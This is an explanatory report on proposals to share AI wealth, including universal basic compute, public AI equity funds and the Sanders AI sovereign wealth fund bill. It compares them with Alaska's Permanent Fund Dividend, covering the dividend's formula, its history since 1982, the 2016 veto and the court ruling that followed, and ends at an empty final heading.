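# Universal Entitlements to AI Compute: Lessons from Oil and Mineral Dividend Funds

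## What is a per-person share of AI compute, and what is an AI dividend?

A per-person share of AI compute would give everyone a portion of the computing capacity that runs artificial intelligence, to use and perhaps to sell. An AI dividend would give everyone a regular cash payment funded by AI profits, AI taxes or a public holding of shares in AI companies. Neither exists yet, though both have prominent advocates, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. Both men worry that if machines come to do most of the work, income will go to the machines' owners, and people who now live on wages will need another claim on what the economy produces.

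Governments have dealt with a smaller version of this problem. Oil and mineral extraction brings in a lot of money with few workers, and several governments have paid, or promised to pay, residents equal shares of it. Some of these schemes are decades old, so we can see what happened after governments made these promises.

### Compute, tokens and rent

Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. Companies meter and sell use of the models in tokens, which are units of text of roughly three quarters of a word. A compute allotment is a quantity or share of this capacity that belongs to one person.

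A fixed quantity of AI compute and a fixed share of it would change differently over time. In February 2025 Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months (quoted in Willison 2025). At that pace, a fixed number of tokens that costs $100 today would cost $1 in two years, for a model of the same quality. A fixed percentage of all capacity would at least grow in volume whenever somebody built another data centre.

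The dividend terms used here come from oil. Suppose a barrel sells for $70 and costs $30 to find, pump and ship, including a normal return for investors. The other $40 is resource rent, which is what a resource earns above the full cost of producing it. A government can in principle take most of the rent without driving the producer away, which is why oil states tax it heavily. A resource dividend is an equal cash payment to each eligible person from oil, gas or mineral wealth. Alaska's is the best known, and paid $1,000 per person in 2025.

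Governments that pay oil dividends usually do so through a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of financial assets that the government owns. About 100 major funds in 67 countries hold more than $15 trillion in total, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* by Sanders's office. A government with such a fund does not have to pay people directly. Norway's fund, the largest, is worth roughly $2 trillion and owns about 1.5 percent of every listed company in the world, according to Weeks in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. The Norwegian parliament spends the fund's payout on public services.

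### Altman's four versions

Altman has been the most persistent proponent of these ideas, and has publicly changed his mind about what people should receive. He presented his first version in a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything". Moore's law is the observation that computer chips double in power every couple of years, and Altman expected AI to lower the price of most goods in a similar way while shifting power from labour to capital. He therefore proposed taxing capital. According to the blogger minami's *Summary*, companies would pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares, landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land each year in dollars, and an American Equity Fund would distribute the proceeds to all adult citizens. The tax on companies would apply only above a certain valuation. Altman estimated that within a decade this could pay every adult $13,500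 a year, according to the blog semiautomaticwaffle (2025).

In May 2024, a host of the All-In podcast raised the worry about jobs and asked Sam Altman about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody with few or no conditions. Altman had been interested in the idea since 2016 and had backed a trial that, according to TechSpot, paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. He still liked giving people money, but he wondered whether the future might look "more like universal basic compute than universal basic income", according to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*. Everybody would get a share of the capacity of GPT-7, a model then two or three generations away, and could use the share, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He called it a "productivity slice" and contrasted it with dollars. He did not say how large the share would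 be, who would guarantee it, or what would happen to it once GPT-8 came out.

He came back to the idea in July 2025 with numbers. The transcript of This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), an episode of the comedian Theo Von's podcast, has him laying out two futures. In one, everybody gets a very capable model free of charge, and merely using it makes people richer, so it does not matter who owns the data centres. In the other, the big gains come from new medicines, energy sources and spaceships that AI systems discover, and most of the value goes to the owners of the computers. For that second case he suggested, as a "crazy idea" and possibly a bad one, that the world might produce 20 quintillion tokens a year. Twelve quintillion would go to the ordinary market, and the other eight to the world's eight billion people in equal parts. People could sell their tokens, or pool them for an art project.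 (He put each person's portion at a trillion tokens; it works out at a billion.)

He was making up the totals as he spoke, so they matter less than the structure. Holding back eight tokens in every twenty amounts to a 40 percent levy on the AI industry's output, collected in tokens. This plan covered everyone alive, whereas the 2021 plan covered only the adult citizens of one country. He preferred tokens to money because he thought a monthly cheque would leave people as spectators, while a share in what AI creates would compound and give them some say in what happens next.

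By the spring of 2026, Altman was saying that he no longer believed in basic income as he once had. He said a fixed cash payment would not meet the need, and Weeks quotes him as wanting "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" instead. Several commentators took this as a reversal, though it seems less of one given that his 2021 essay already had companies paying in shares. His 2026 remarks did leave out the tax, for which the American Equity Fund had specified a rate, a base and who would pay.

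### The fund proposals of 2026

OpenAI's plan was vaguer on this point than its chief executive's earlier essay. The company released a twelve-page paper on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Its main proposal was a Public Wealth Fund, through which all citizens, even those who own no investments, would share in the gains from AI. According to the passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would buy diversified, long-term assets in both AI companies and the wider set of firms that adopt AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". Policymakers and AI companies would work out together where the initial money came from.

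The paper also contained a "Right to AI". According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI argued that access to AI is as basic to taking part in the economy as literacy or electricity. This is the paper's closest proposal to universal basic compute, but it is much weaker because it sets no quantity per person and gives people nothing to sell. OpenAI also wrote that participation "should not depend on access to the most powerful models", only on access to AI that is useful and affordable. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* likened the idea to CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups proposed in SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. OpenAI had lobbied the governor to veto the bill, and he did.

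OpenAI describes the ideas in its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as exploratory on the page that accompanies it. By 9 June the company had received more than 400 responses, had closed the inbox and was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000.

In South Korea, Kim Yong-beom, the policy chief in the presidential office, proposed on social media in May 2026 that the country consider a "citizen dividend" funded by the AI industry's excess profits. The market value of Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI data centres, had climbed into the trillion-dollar range, and Kim saw a chance for Korea to be the first country to return the exceptional profits of the AI age to its people. The stock market fell by as much as 5 percent that day, and officials quickly explained that Kim did not mean a windfall tax on companies, according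 to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn and 鲍 (Bao), in *美国版“AI全民红利*. Without a windfall tax, the obvious remaining source is ordinary tax revenue from the booming industry, which would make the dividend a much smaller promise than it first sounded.

The American debate reached the White House on 5 June, when Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies about federal stakes in them. He said that under some concepts pieces could go to the public, "where the American public essentially becomes a partner". He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was not taking part in the plan, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). His administration had already invested in nearly ten companies, with a commitment to hold up to 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Passing a stake on to citizens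 would be new, and *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no legal mechanism for it existed. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, immediately objected that it would fuse the state with the industry.

Altman first proposed government shareholdings to the administration early in 2025. Reports differ on what OpenAI has offered. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the gift at between 1 and 5 percent of the company, with no taxpayer money in the fund. In early July the Financial Times reported a figure of 5 percent, which other outlets relayed in two ways. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) described an offer of OpenAI's own shares, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, described a plan for all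 the leading AI companies to give 5 percent each. These two versions differ greatly in value. At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's headline, 5 percent of OpenAI alone is about $42 billion, or some $125 of capital for each American, and the annual yield would be smaller.

Sanders proposed taking ten times that percentage, and from every large AI company, in a bill he previewed in the New York Times at the start of June and introduced on 18 June. Any company with $200 million or more in yearly receipts from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of its equity, in shares, within 90 days. Companies that crossed the threshold later would pay then. Firms with both AI and other businesses would have to split them, so that the public would receive half of the AI business only. Rules against moving offshore would apply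 to companies that tried to leave. Under Altman's 2021 proposal for a tax of 2.5 percent a year, the public's holding would pass one half after about 27 years if nobody sold.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Five seats would go to people with backgrounds in labour, large-fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. The commission could use its votes to block company decisions that it judged harmful. Sanders considers this the main difference between his plan and Altman's, because a public that only collects returns has no power to refuse anything.

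According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, paying out 5 percent of a $7 trillion fund each year would provide $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each person in the country. But the money would go first to the Treasury, for health care, education and housing as well as direct payments, and the bill does not set how much must go to direct payments. The fund also could not sell its shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reported that Sanders expected the money to come from company dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit.

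On 9 June, nine days before Sanders's bill appeared, Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) noted that the public-stake plans did not say who would sit on a fund's board, whether the fund would vote its shares, or how a dividend would reach households. The bill settles the first two questions, but nobody has settled the third.

None of these plans had become law or paid anyone by December 2026. Through the summer, the American fund was still a topic for opinion pieces. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a government shareholder as protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. The Sanders bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and it lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms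 (law firm WilmerHale, "The 2026 Midterms and AI", November 2026), so a new version could get a hearing, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

The phrase "AI dividend" has spread faster than any of the mechanisms. James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Texas, built a campaign platform around it. He told a crowd in Arlington that if AI companies were going to use the public's intellectual property, the public wanted its "royalty checks", according to Knight's *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (2026). In September, Trump used the word "dividend" for something else, a promise of $5,000 to every American adult if Republicans kept control of Congress. CBS News' *Why you shouldn't bank on Trump's $5,000 dividends happening* (2026) advised readers not to count on it, and the election has since removed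 that condition.

It is hard to say how many voters want any of this. Fortune reported signs of cross-party support for some form of public ownership, but that is weak evidence of support for a particular bill. A person may want a yearly cheque without wanting the government to take half of a company, or want the government to hold voting shares without caring about the cheque, so a useful poll would have to cover these separately. In the nearest published figure, from August 2025, Abacus Data found that 32 percent of Canadians considered a basic income guarantee the most effective way to soften AI's impact on jobs. Respondents had to choose the best of several remedies, so the figure does not measure how many would accept a basic income, and the question did not cover ownership.

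### Who would control the capital

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, imagine an economy in which AI and robots can do nearly all work. They compare schemes for sharing its income by how much control each would give ordinary people over the capital that produces it. Philanthropy ranks lowest because it gives them none. Universal basic income comes next, since citizens control capital only through their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate it. A sovereign wealth fund gives them more control because the state can also act as a shareholder, and can keep collecting dividends from a company that moves abroad. Universal basic capital, in which each person owns income-earning assets outright, perhaps with limits on selling them, removes the state as an intermediary. Universal basic capital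 with "kill switches" ranks highest. These devices would let each owner shut down some physical piece of equipment, much as workers today can withhold their labour in a strike.

The order matters to Trammell and Ho because of a worry about the long run. On this view, the welfare state grew up when elites needed workers and workers could organise. Once nobody needs their labour, a yearly cheque depends on the goodwill of those who pay for it. Trammell and Ho do not fully endorse this argument, because every rich country has for generations made large transfers to people whose labour employers do not much value, above all the old. They also admit that control cannot really be ranked on a single scale. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than millions of scattered small shareholders would have.

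Another difficulty is that people given cash can buy shares themselves, so giving them shares directly needs a justification. Trammell and Ho identify three possible reasons. People may save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership may harm everyone, for instance by giving a few people undue political power, so spreading it could also benefit people who receive no shares. And a single large fund may manage money more cheaply than millions of people could separately, or invest in private companies that individuals cannot. These reasons parallel the standard arguments for giving people food stamps instead of money.

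For the comparison with oil, the AI proposals fall into three groups based on what each person receives. The first group provides compute in kind. It includes Altman's proposals for a slice of GPT-7 and an equal division of tokens and, loosely, the Right to AI. Trammell and Ho don't list this group separately; the closest entry on their list is universal basic services, the free public provision of necessities. A compute allotment gives its holder real control over what a machine works on, but no vote on who builds the machine or the terms on which it runs. If the holder is allowed to sell the allotment and does so every month, it becomes a basic income that varies with the market price of tokens.

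In the second family, people own assets. The share component of the American Equity Fund is the clearest case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a similar idea in June 2026, listing "universal capital accounts" alongside a basic income that taxes on the relevant companies could finance. Trump's "pieces" for the public would belong here if he meant shares in people's own names, but he has not said so. Talarico's slogan is ambiguous, because owning a company is quite different from receiving royalty cheques.

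Alaska's dividend belongs to the third family, cash from a fund. OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund also fits most naturally here, although the company describes it as a stake for every citizen, because the fund would own the assets and citizens would receive the returns. Kim's citizen dividend would also be cash, as would the "universal high income" that Elon Musk wants the federal government to pay by cheque, though neither Kim nor Musk described a fund. The Sanders bill is harder to classify. It would give the public collectively more power over AI companies than any other proposal here, but individuals would have nothing to sell, borrow against or leave to their children. Each person would receive whatever Congress and the Treasury decided to pay out that year.

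## How does Alaska turn oil money into a yearly payment to each resident?

Alaska's state government owns the oil and gas beneath state land. Companies that lease the land pay the state a royalty, a share of the value of what they produce. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25 percent of these royalties and other mineral income, such as lease payments, into the Alaska Permanent Fund. State law later raised the share to 50 percent for leases issued after 1979. The state keeps the rest to spend.

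The 25 cents becomes part of the fund's principal, which the state may invest but not spend. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, a state-owned company, invests it in shares, bonds, property and private companies around the world. Profits can be spent only once they turn into cash, so if the corporation buys a share for $100 and the price rises to $150, the extra $50 can't be spent until the corporation sells the share. The realised earnings, which are share dividends, bond interest, rents and profits from sales, go into a second account called the earnings reserve. The legislature can spend money from that account by a simple majority vote, according to the corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

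Each year the legislature moves money from the earnings reserve to the state's general fund, which pays for public services. Since 2018 state law has capped this transfer at 5 percent of the Permanent Fund's average value over several years, and the transfer cannot exceed the reserve's balance. The legislature then decides how much to spend on dividends, and the Permanent Fund Dividend Division, part of the state's revenue department, pays them. To receive a dividend, residents must apply between January and March and must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous year.

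Of each dollar of royalty, 25 cents goes into the fund, and a 5 percent draw on that is 1.25 cents a year. In the budget year that ended in June 2026, the state drew $3.8 billion and spent a little over $600 million of it, about a sixth, on the 2025 dividend of $1,000. So roughly a fifth of a cent of the original dollar went to residents that year, and about one cent went to public services. The same 25 cents can yield a similar amount every year after that, as long as the fund keeps its value.

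### The formula in state law

The legislature did not calculate the first dividend, in 1982. The $1,000 was an arbitrary round number, according to Persily (2026), in *Permanent Fund Has Been Permanent for 50 Years*, a talk to an Alaskan policy forum. From 1983 to 2015 the state used a formula, which Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018) reproduces in part. It begins with the fund's realised income over the last five financial years. The state adds up the five years, takes 21 percent of the total, and allots half of the result to dividends. It then makes some small adjustments, such as adding money left over from the year before and subtracting running costs, and divides by the number of eligible people:

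Dividend = (five years' realised income × 0.21 ÷ 2 + adjustments) ÷ eligible people

A plain five-year average would be 20 percent of the five-year total, so 21 percent is slightly more than the average. The law also caps the amount available at the latest year's income plus the balance already in the earnings reserve.

Committee papers of the Alaska Legislature include the revenue department's calculation of the 2014 payment. The fund's realised income for the financial years 2010 to 2014 was $1,590 million, $2,143 million, $1,568 million, $2,928 million and $3,531 million, a total of $11,760 million. The department took 21 percent of that total, $2,469.6 million, and halved it to get $1,234.8 million. After the adjustments, $1,208.6 million remained for about 641,500 people, or $1,884 each.

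The 2013 dividend was only $900. The fund had realised a loss of roughly $2.5 billion in the financial year 2009, during the crash, and that year stayed in the five-year total through 2013. When it dropped out in 2014, the dividend more than doubled. Averaging over five years smooths the payments, but it also meant that the 2009 loss was still reducing them four years later.

The formula was still in state law in January 2025 (FindLaw, 2025), but the state stopped following it in 2016, when falling oil revenue had left a budget shortfall. The fund realised $25.0 billion over the five years to June 2025, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund*. Under the formula, about $2.6 billion of that would have gone to dividends, or around $4,200 for each recipient. *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Stone, 2025) reports that Governor Mike Dunleavy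 had proposed roughly $3,900 and legislators approved $1,000.

### How large it is now

The fund was worth $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows to* (2026). Its transfer supplied about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted general revenue, the money legislators can spend on anything. Alaska has no state income tax or state sales tax, so it has little besides oil revenue to rely on if the fund performs poorly.

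The 2026 payment was $1,200, made up of a $1,000 Permanent Fund dividend (PFD) and a $200 energy relief payment. Nearly 600,000 people were due to receive it, for a total of roughly $720 million, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The extra $200 came from unexpected oil revenue, not the fund's investments. Oil prices had risen far above the state's forecast because of the Iran war, and legislators shared some of the gain with residents, according to Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*. Even at $1,000 each, the dividend is one of the largest items in the state budget. In 2025, only the education department, at $1.4 billion, and the health department, at $1.1 billion, cost more, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000 and arrives starting Oct* (2025).

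Alaska's fund holds about $124,000 for each resident, roughly six times what the Sanders fund would hold for each American, but the two yearly payments are about the same. This is because the Sanders payment is calculated as if the whole yearly draw went to individuals, while Alaska spends most of its draw on public services. If Alaska had paid out its entire $3.8 billion draw, each recipient would have received about $6,000.

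### Dividends since 1982

The amounts up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The inflation-adjusted figures are approximate and use the US consumer price index.

| Year | Paid ($) | In 2025 dollars | Year | Paid ($) | In 2025 dollars | Year | Paid ($) | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1,000 | 3,340 | 1997 | 1,297 | 2,600 | 2012 | 878 | 1,230 |
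| 1983 | 386 | 1,250 | 1998 | 1,541 | 3,040 | 2013 | 900 | 1,240 |
| 1984 | 331 | 1,030 | 1999 | 1,770 | 3,420 | 2014 | 1,884 | 2,560 |
| 1985 | 404 | 1,210 | 2000 | 1,964 | 3,670 | 2015 | 2,072 | 2,810 |
| 1986 | 556 | 1,630 | 2001 | 1,850 | 3,360 | 2016 | 1,022 | 1,370 |
| 1987 | 708 | 2,010 | 2002 | 1,541 | 2,760 | 2017 | 1,100 | 1,450 |
| 1988 | 827 | 2,250 | 2003 | 1,108 | 1,940 | 2018 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
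| 1989 | 873 | 2,270 | 2004 | 920 | 1,570 | 2019 | 1,606 | 2,020 |
| 1990 | 953 | 2,350 | 2005 | 846 | 1,390 | 2020 | 992 | 1,230 |
| 1991 | 931 | 2,200 | 2006 | 1,107 | 1,770 | 2021 | 1,114 | 1,320 |
| 1992 | 916 | 2,100 | 2007 | 1,654 | 2,570 | 2022 | 3,284 | 3,610 |
| 1993 | 949 | 2,120 | 2008 | 2,069 | 3,090 | 2023 | 1,312 | 1,390 |
| 1994 | 984 | 2,140 | 2009 | 1,305 | 1,960 | 2024 | 1,702 | 1,750 |
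| 1995 | 990 | 2,090 | 2010 | 1,281 | 1,890 | 2025 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1996 | 1,131 | 2,320 | 2011 | 1,174 | 1,680 | 2026 | 1,200 | – |

In 2008 residents also received a separate $1,200 "resource rebate" (Petersburg Pilot, *This year's $2,072 PFD is highest ever*, 2015), which the table leaves out. The 2022, 2024 and 2026 payments include energy relief, according to Keithley's *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (2026).

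Alaska paid its largest dividend, adjusted for inflation, in 2000, at the end of a long boom in share prices and soon after oil had been very cheap. Once the fund had grown large, a resident's payment depended much more on world stock markets than on the price of oil.

The 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest after inflation, though the 1984 payment came close. The 2026 dividend, without the energy payment, was also $1,000, after another year of rising prices. The payment was worth more than $2,000 in 2025 dollars in 20 of the 29 years from 1987 to 2015, but in only three of the next ten.

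Alaskans have also grown richer, so the dividend matters less to them. The economist Brett Watson calculated for White (2025) that a typical household's dividends fell from about 9 percent of its annual income in 1982, or four and a half weeks' worth, to about 3 percent in 2025, or a week and a half's worth.

### Why Alaska saved the money, and why it paid people

Oil companies found the huge Prudhoe Bay field on Alaska's northern coast in 1968. The next year the state auctioned leases there for $900 million, enough at the time to run the state government for about a decade. It spent all the money on infrastructure and social programmes before any oil went through the pipeline in 1977. In April 1975 Terry Gardiner, a state legislator, wrote to Alaskan newspapers that people all over the state were asking, "What happened to the $900 million from Prudhoe Bay?"

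The founders drew two lessons from this. The first was that oil would run out, so some of the income should go into an asset that would keep earning money afterwards. The second was that legislators would probably spend a windfall badly, so the money should be kept where they could not easily reach it. These aims are separate, because a state could save a great deal and still let politicians waste the savings, or spend its oil money carefully and leave nothing for later.

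The founders needed a constitutional amendment because Alaska's constitution did not allow the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose. An amendment also meant that legislators could not spend the principal without another public vote. Voters approved it by 75,588 to 38,518, according to a history from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation. The amendment did not settle what the fund should invest in, and legislators argued about that for four years. Some state senators wanted a development bank that would lend to projects within Alaska. Their opponents, mostly in the House, wanted a trust fund that would invest for a return. The trust fund's supporters won, and in 1980 the state set up the corporation to manage the investments. A columnist in Anchorage Daily News' *40 years of writing about the Permanent Fund and its place in* (2017) thought that the fund would no longer exist if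 the development bank had won.

The Alaska Permanent Fund began with a deposit of $734,000 on 28 February 1977, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's history. The corporation's anniversary page, *Stewardship for Generations*, gives the same amount, but its trustees mistakenly give $734 million in *Half a Century of the Alaska Permanent Fund*, published for the anniversary in 2026.

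The smaller figure is right. For $734 million to be a quarter of the state's mineral income, that income would have had to be nearly $3 billion before the pipeline opened, more than three times what the Prudhoe Bay auction raised. The Alaska Legislature's *An Act Providing for interim management of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (1977) also required deposits at least once a month, so the first one would naturally be small. The Anchorage columnist recalled that the fund earned $45,000 in interest in its first five months, an amount $734 million would earn in less than a day at 5 percent.

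The amendment did not mention payments to individuals. That idea came from Jay Hammond, a Republican elected governor in 1974. As mayor of Bristol Bay, a small fishing borough, Hammond had watched outsiders take nearly all the salmon while local people got almost none of the profits or jobs. He proposed a 3 percent tax on the catch for an investment fund that would pay residents a yearly dividend, but voters rejected it. According to The Intercept's *A "Social Wealth Fund" Could be the Next Big Idea*, he kept quiet about dividends while he campaigned for the Permanent Fund and made them his main cause once the amendment had passed.

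The case for the dividend was partly about fairness, since Alaskans owned the oil together and could expect to get something from it directly. It was also political, because people who receive a cheque from a fund every year have a reason to watch what politicians do with it. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey, researchers at the University of Alaska Anchorage, give the political reason as the legislature's motive for creating the dividend in 1980. Their 2016 study, attached to Rauscher's *Hearing Request for House Bills 65 and 66* (2017), calls the dividend an unequivocal success on this count because the fund had grown to $55 billion.

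That is probably too strong. The constitution stopped legislators from spending the principal, so the fund would have grown without any dividend. The money that legislators could have spent but chose to save is better evidence for Hammond's argument. By the end of 2025 they had moved $27.6 billion from earnings into principal to offset inflation, plus $8.3 billion in special deposits. Voters who expected a dividend may well have encouraged this. But Alaska is a single case, and Norway has saved far more per person without paying a dividend.

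## Did Alaska's dividend survive its politicians?

Hammond expected the dividend to protect the fund, because politicians who wanted to raid it would face several hundred thousand voters who stood to lose money. Hammond, Goldsmith and colleagues describe how Nancy Birdsall and Arvind Subramanian proposed the idea for Iraq in 2004, inspired partly by Alaska's apparent success in restraining its politicians.

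Critics agree that the cheques give voters a stake in the fund, but they expect those voters to want large payments now, at the expense of schools, roads and the fund itself. *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* credits the dividend with protecting the fund from frivolous projects, but also points out that other sovereign wealth funds have prospered without one. It counts lost earnings among the dividend's costs, since the fund cannot invest money it has paid out.

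### From a formula to a yearly bargain

From 1983 to 2015, Alaskans received the full dividend set by the formula. In 1999 the governor held an advisory vote on using some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget. Although the state would have paid dividends and inflation-proofed the fund first, 83 percent of voters said no.

Between 2014 and 2016 the price of oil fell by more than half, and oil paid for most of Alaska's government. Legislators covered the gap from other savings. Governor Bill Walker told Ross, a radio reporter, in 2018 that they spent $14 billion before they touched the fund's earnings. This is better evidence for Hammond's theory than the vote, because it shows that politicians who needed money emptied the accounts that paid no dividends before turning to the fund that did. But it also fits the critics' view, since the state ran down its reserves rather than cut dividends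 or bring back an income tax.

In May 2016 the legislature approved another dividend under the formula, estimated to cost $1.362 billion. In June Walker used his line-item veto to cut the sum to $695.65 million, so residents received $1,022 each instead of about $2,000. Legislators met in July and could have restored the money with a three-quarters majority, but they let the cut stand.

Walker's administration said the cut would save the programme. The Juneau Empire's *Walker limits PFD checks to $1,000* reports his claim that the fund, then worth about $52 billion, would otherwise have run out in four years. That cannot be literally true, because the constitution forbids spending the principal. The money at risk was in the earnings reserve, which funds the dividends, so emptying it would have stopped them.

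### Wielechowski v. State

Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, and two former legislators sued to undo the veto. Alaska's constitution bans dedicating revenue, or reserving it in advance for one purpose, but the first sentence of the 1976 amendment exempts the Permanent Fund's share of mineral income. The next sentence puts the income the fund earns in the general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". The plaintiffs argued that the dividend formula was such a law. If they were right, the money would go to residents every year without a vote by the legislature, and a governor could not veto it.

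The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in August 2017. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, the justices held that the exception covers only money going into the fund. The disputed sentence lets the legislature keep the income outside the general fund, as it does with the earnings reserve, but not commit that income to a purpose for years ahead. The justices found no sign that the amendment's drafters or the voters of 1976 had intended more. The ballot summary had described the income as "available for appropriation" unless the law provided otherwise.

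The legislature's past practice supported the same conclusion. It had appropriated money for the dividend every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this problem, and a 1983 state legal opinion had warned that paying the dividend without an appropriation was arguably unconstitutional. The court concluded that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The formula had therefore never been binding, and legislators and governors had followed it for 33 years by choice.

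The Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017) noted that, under the ruling, the legislature's own reduction of the 2017 dividend was also constitutional.

In 2018 the legislature passed the law that allows a yearly draw of about 5 percent for government and dividends. Walker told Ross that it "ensures there will be a dividend". But the legislature also kept the old dividend formula, which can take most of the draw. For the 2025 dividend, the formula called for about $2.6 billion of the $3.8 billion draw. Following both the formula and the limit would have left $1.2 billion for public services, which actually received about $3.1 billion.

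Legislators took the limit more seriously than the formula. In 2021 they argued over whether to exceed the limit, but the budget plan stayed within it, according to the Juneau Empire. Both rules are ordinary statutes about the same money, so their legal status doesn't explain the difference. Legislators probably favored the limit because it gave them a dependable sum to spend, while following the formula would have used up most of that sum.

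### What survived and what did not

Legislators set aside $685 million for the 2025 dividend (Hernandez, *Alaska Senate Passes Balanced FY 2026 Budget With $150M Fiscal Buffer*), a little over a quarter of what the formula called for. Estimates of the formula payment per person vary, and Bohrer (2025), in *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund*, put it at about $3,800. In 2016, residents received roughly half of the formula amount.

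Alaska's dividend was $1,022 in 2016 and $1,000 in 2025, even though the fund grew from about $52 billion to $83 billion over the same period. After inflation, residents received less in 2025 than in 2016.

Legislators have also tried informal rules. In 2024 they gave the dividend 25 percent of the yearly draw, or roughly $1,360 per recipient, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024). The share was also 25 percent in 2023, but it fell to 18 percent in 2025.

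| Feature | Legal protection | Who can change it | Record since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | State constitution | Two-thirds of each house, then the voters | Nobody has spent it |
| Formula | Ordinary statute | A majority of legislators, who can also ignore it | Still in law, unused |
| Size of the payment | Yearly appropriation | A majority of legislators; the governor can reduce it | About half the formula amount in 2016, about a quarter in 2025 |
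| A payment every year | Yearly appropriation | The same | Paid every year from 1982 to 2026 |
| Near-universal eligibility | Ordinary statute | A majority of legislators | More than 600,000 recipients among about 740,000 residents in 2025 |

The law protects the payment's existence no better than its size, yet the dividend has been paid 45 years in a row. The most likely reason is Hammond's constituency. Legislators could have saved hundreds of millions of dollars by skipping a year, but they have never dared to. The same voters have done much less to defend the amount, perhaps because everybody would notice a missing cheque, while few people know what the formula would have paid.

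Even the principal is protected only in dollar terms, so legislators have to vote to move earnings into it to offset inflation. In the year to June 2026, the fund earned $8.2 billion, and legislators moved none of it into the principal for the second year running, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026).

### Are dividends larger in election years?

Since politicians began to set the amount, many Alaskans have suspected them of paying more when they need votes. Alaskans elect the whole state House and half of the Senate in even-numbered years. From 2016 to 2026 the payment averaged $1,633 in those years, counting energy relief, and $1,226 in odd years. Most of the gap comes from 2022, when residents received $3,284. Without that year, the even-year average is $1,303, only $77 more than the odd-year average.

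Governor Mike Dunleavy was running for re-election in 2022, but oil prices had also surged after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the state had far more to spend. Payments were much smaller in 2018 and 2026, which were also election years for governor. The dividend was $1,600 in 2018 and $1,606 in 2019, when there was no election.

The energy relief payments are more suspicious. Alaska has made four, in 2008, 2022, 2024 and 2026, all election years. If even and odd years were equally likely, that would happen by chance one time in sixteen. But oil was expensive in at least three of those years, which gave legislators more money to distribute. Eleven payments are too few to separate the effect of elections from that of oil prices.

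The votes themselves are stronger evidence of pressure for large payments. In 2022 the Senate approved $5,500 a person, according to the Peninsula Clarion's *After House balks at bigger figure, budget OK'd with $3,200 payout*. The House refused, and negotiators settled on $3,850, part of which would have come from the Constitutional Budget Reserve, the state's main savings account. A simple majority would have approved that spending, but drawing on the account takes a three-quarters vote in each house. The House fell one vote short, so residents received about $600 less.

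### Attempts to put the dividend in the constitution

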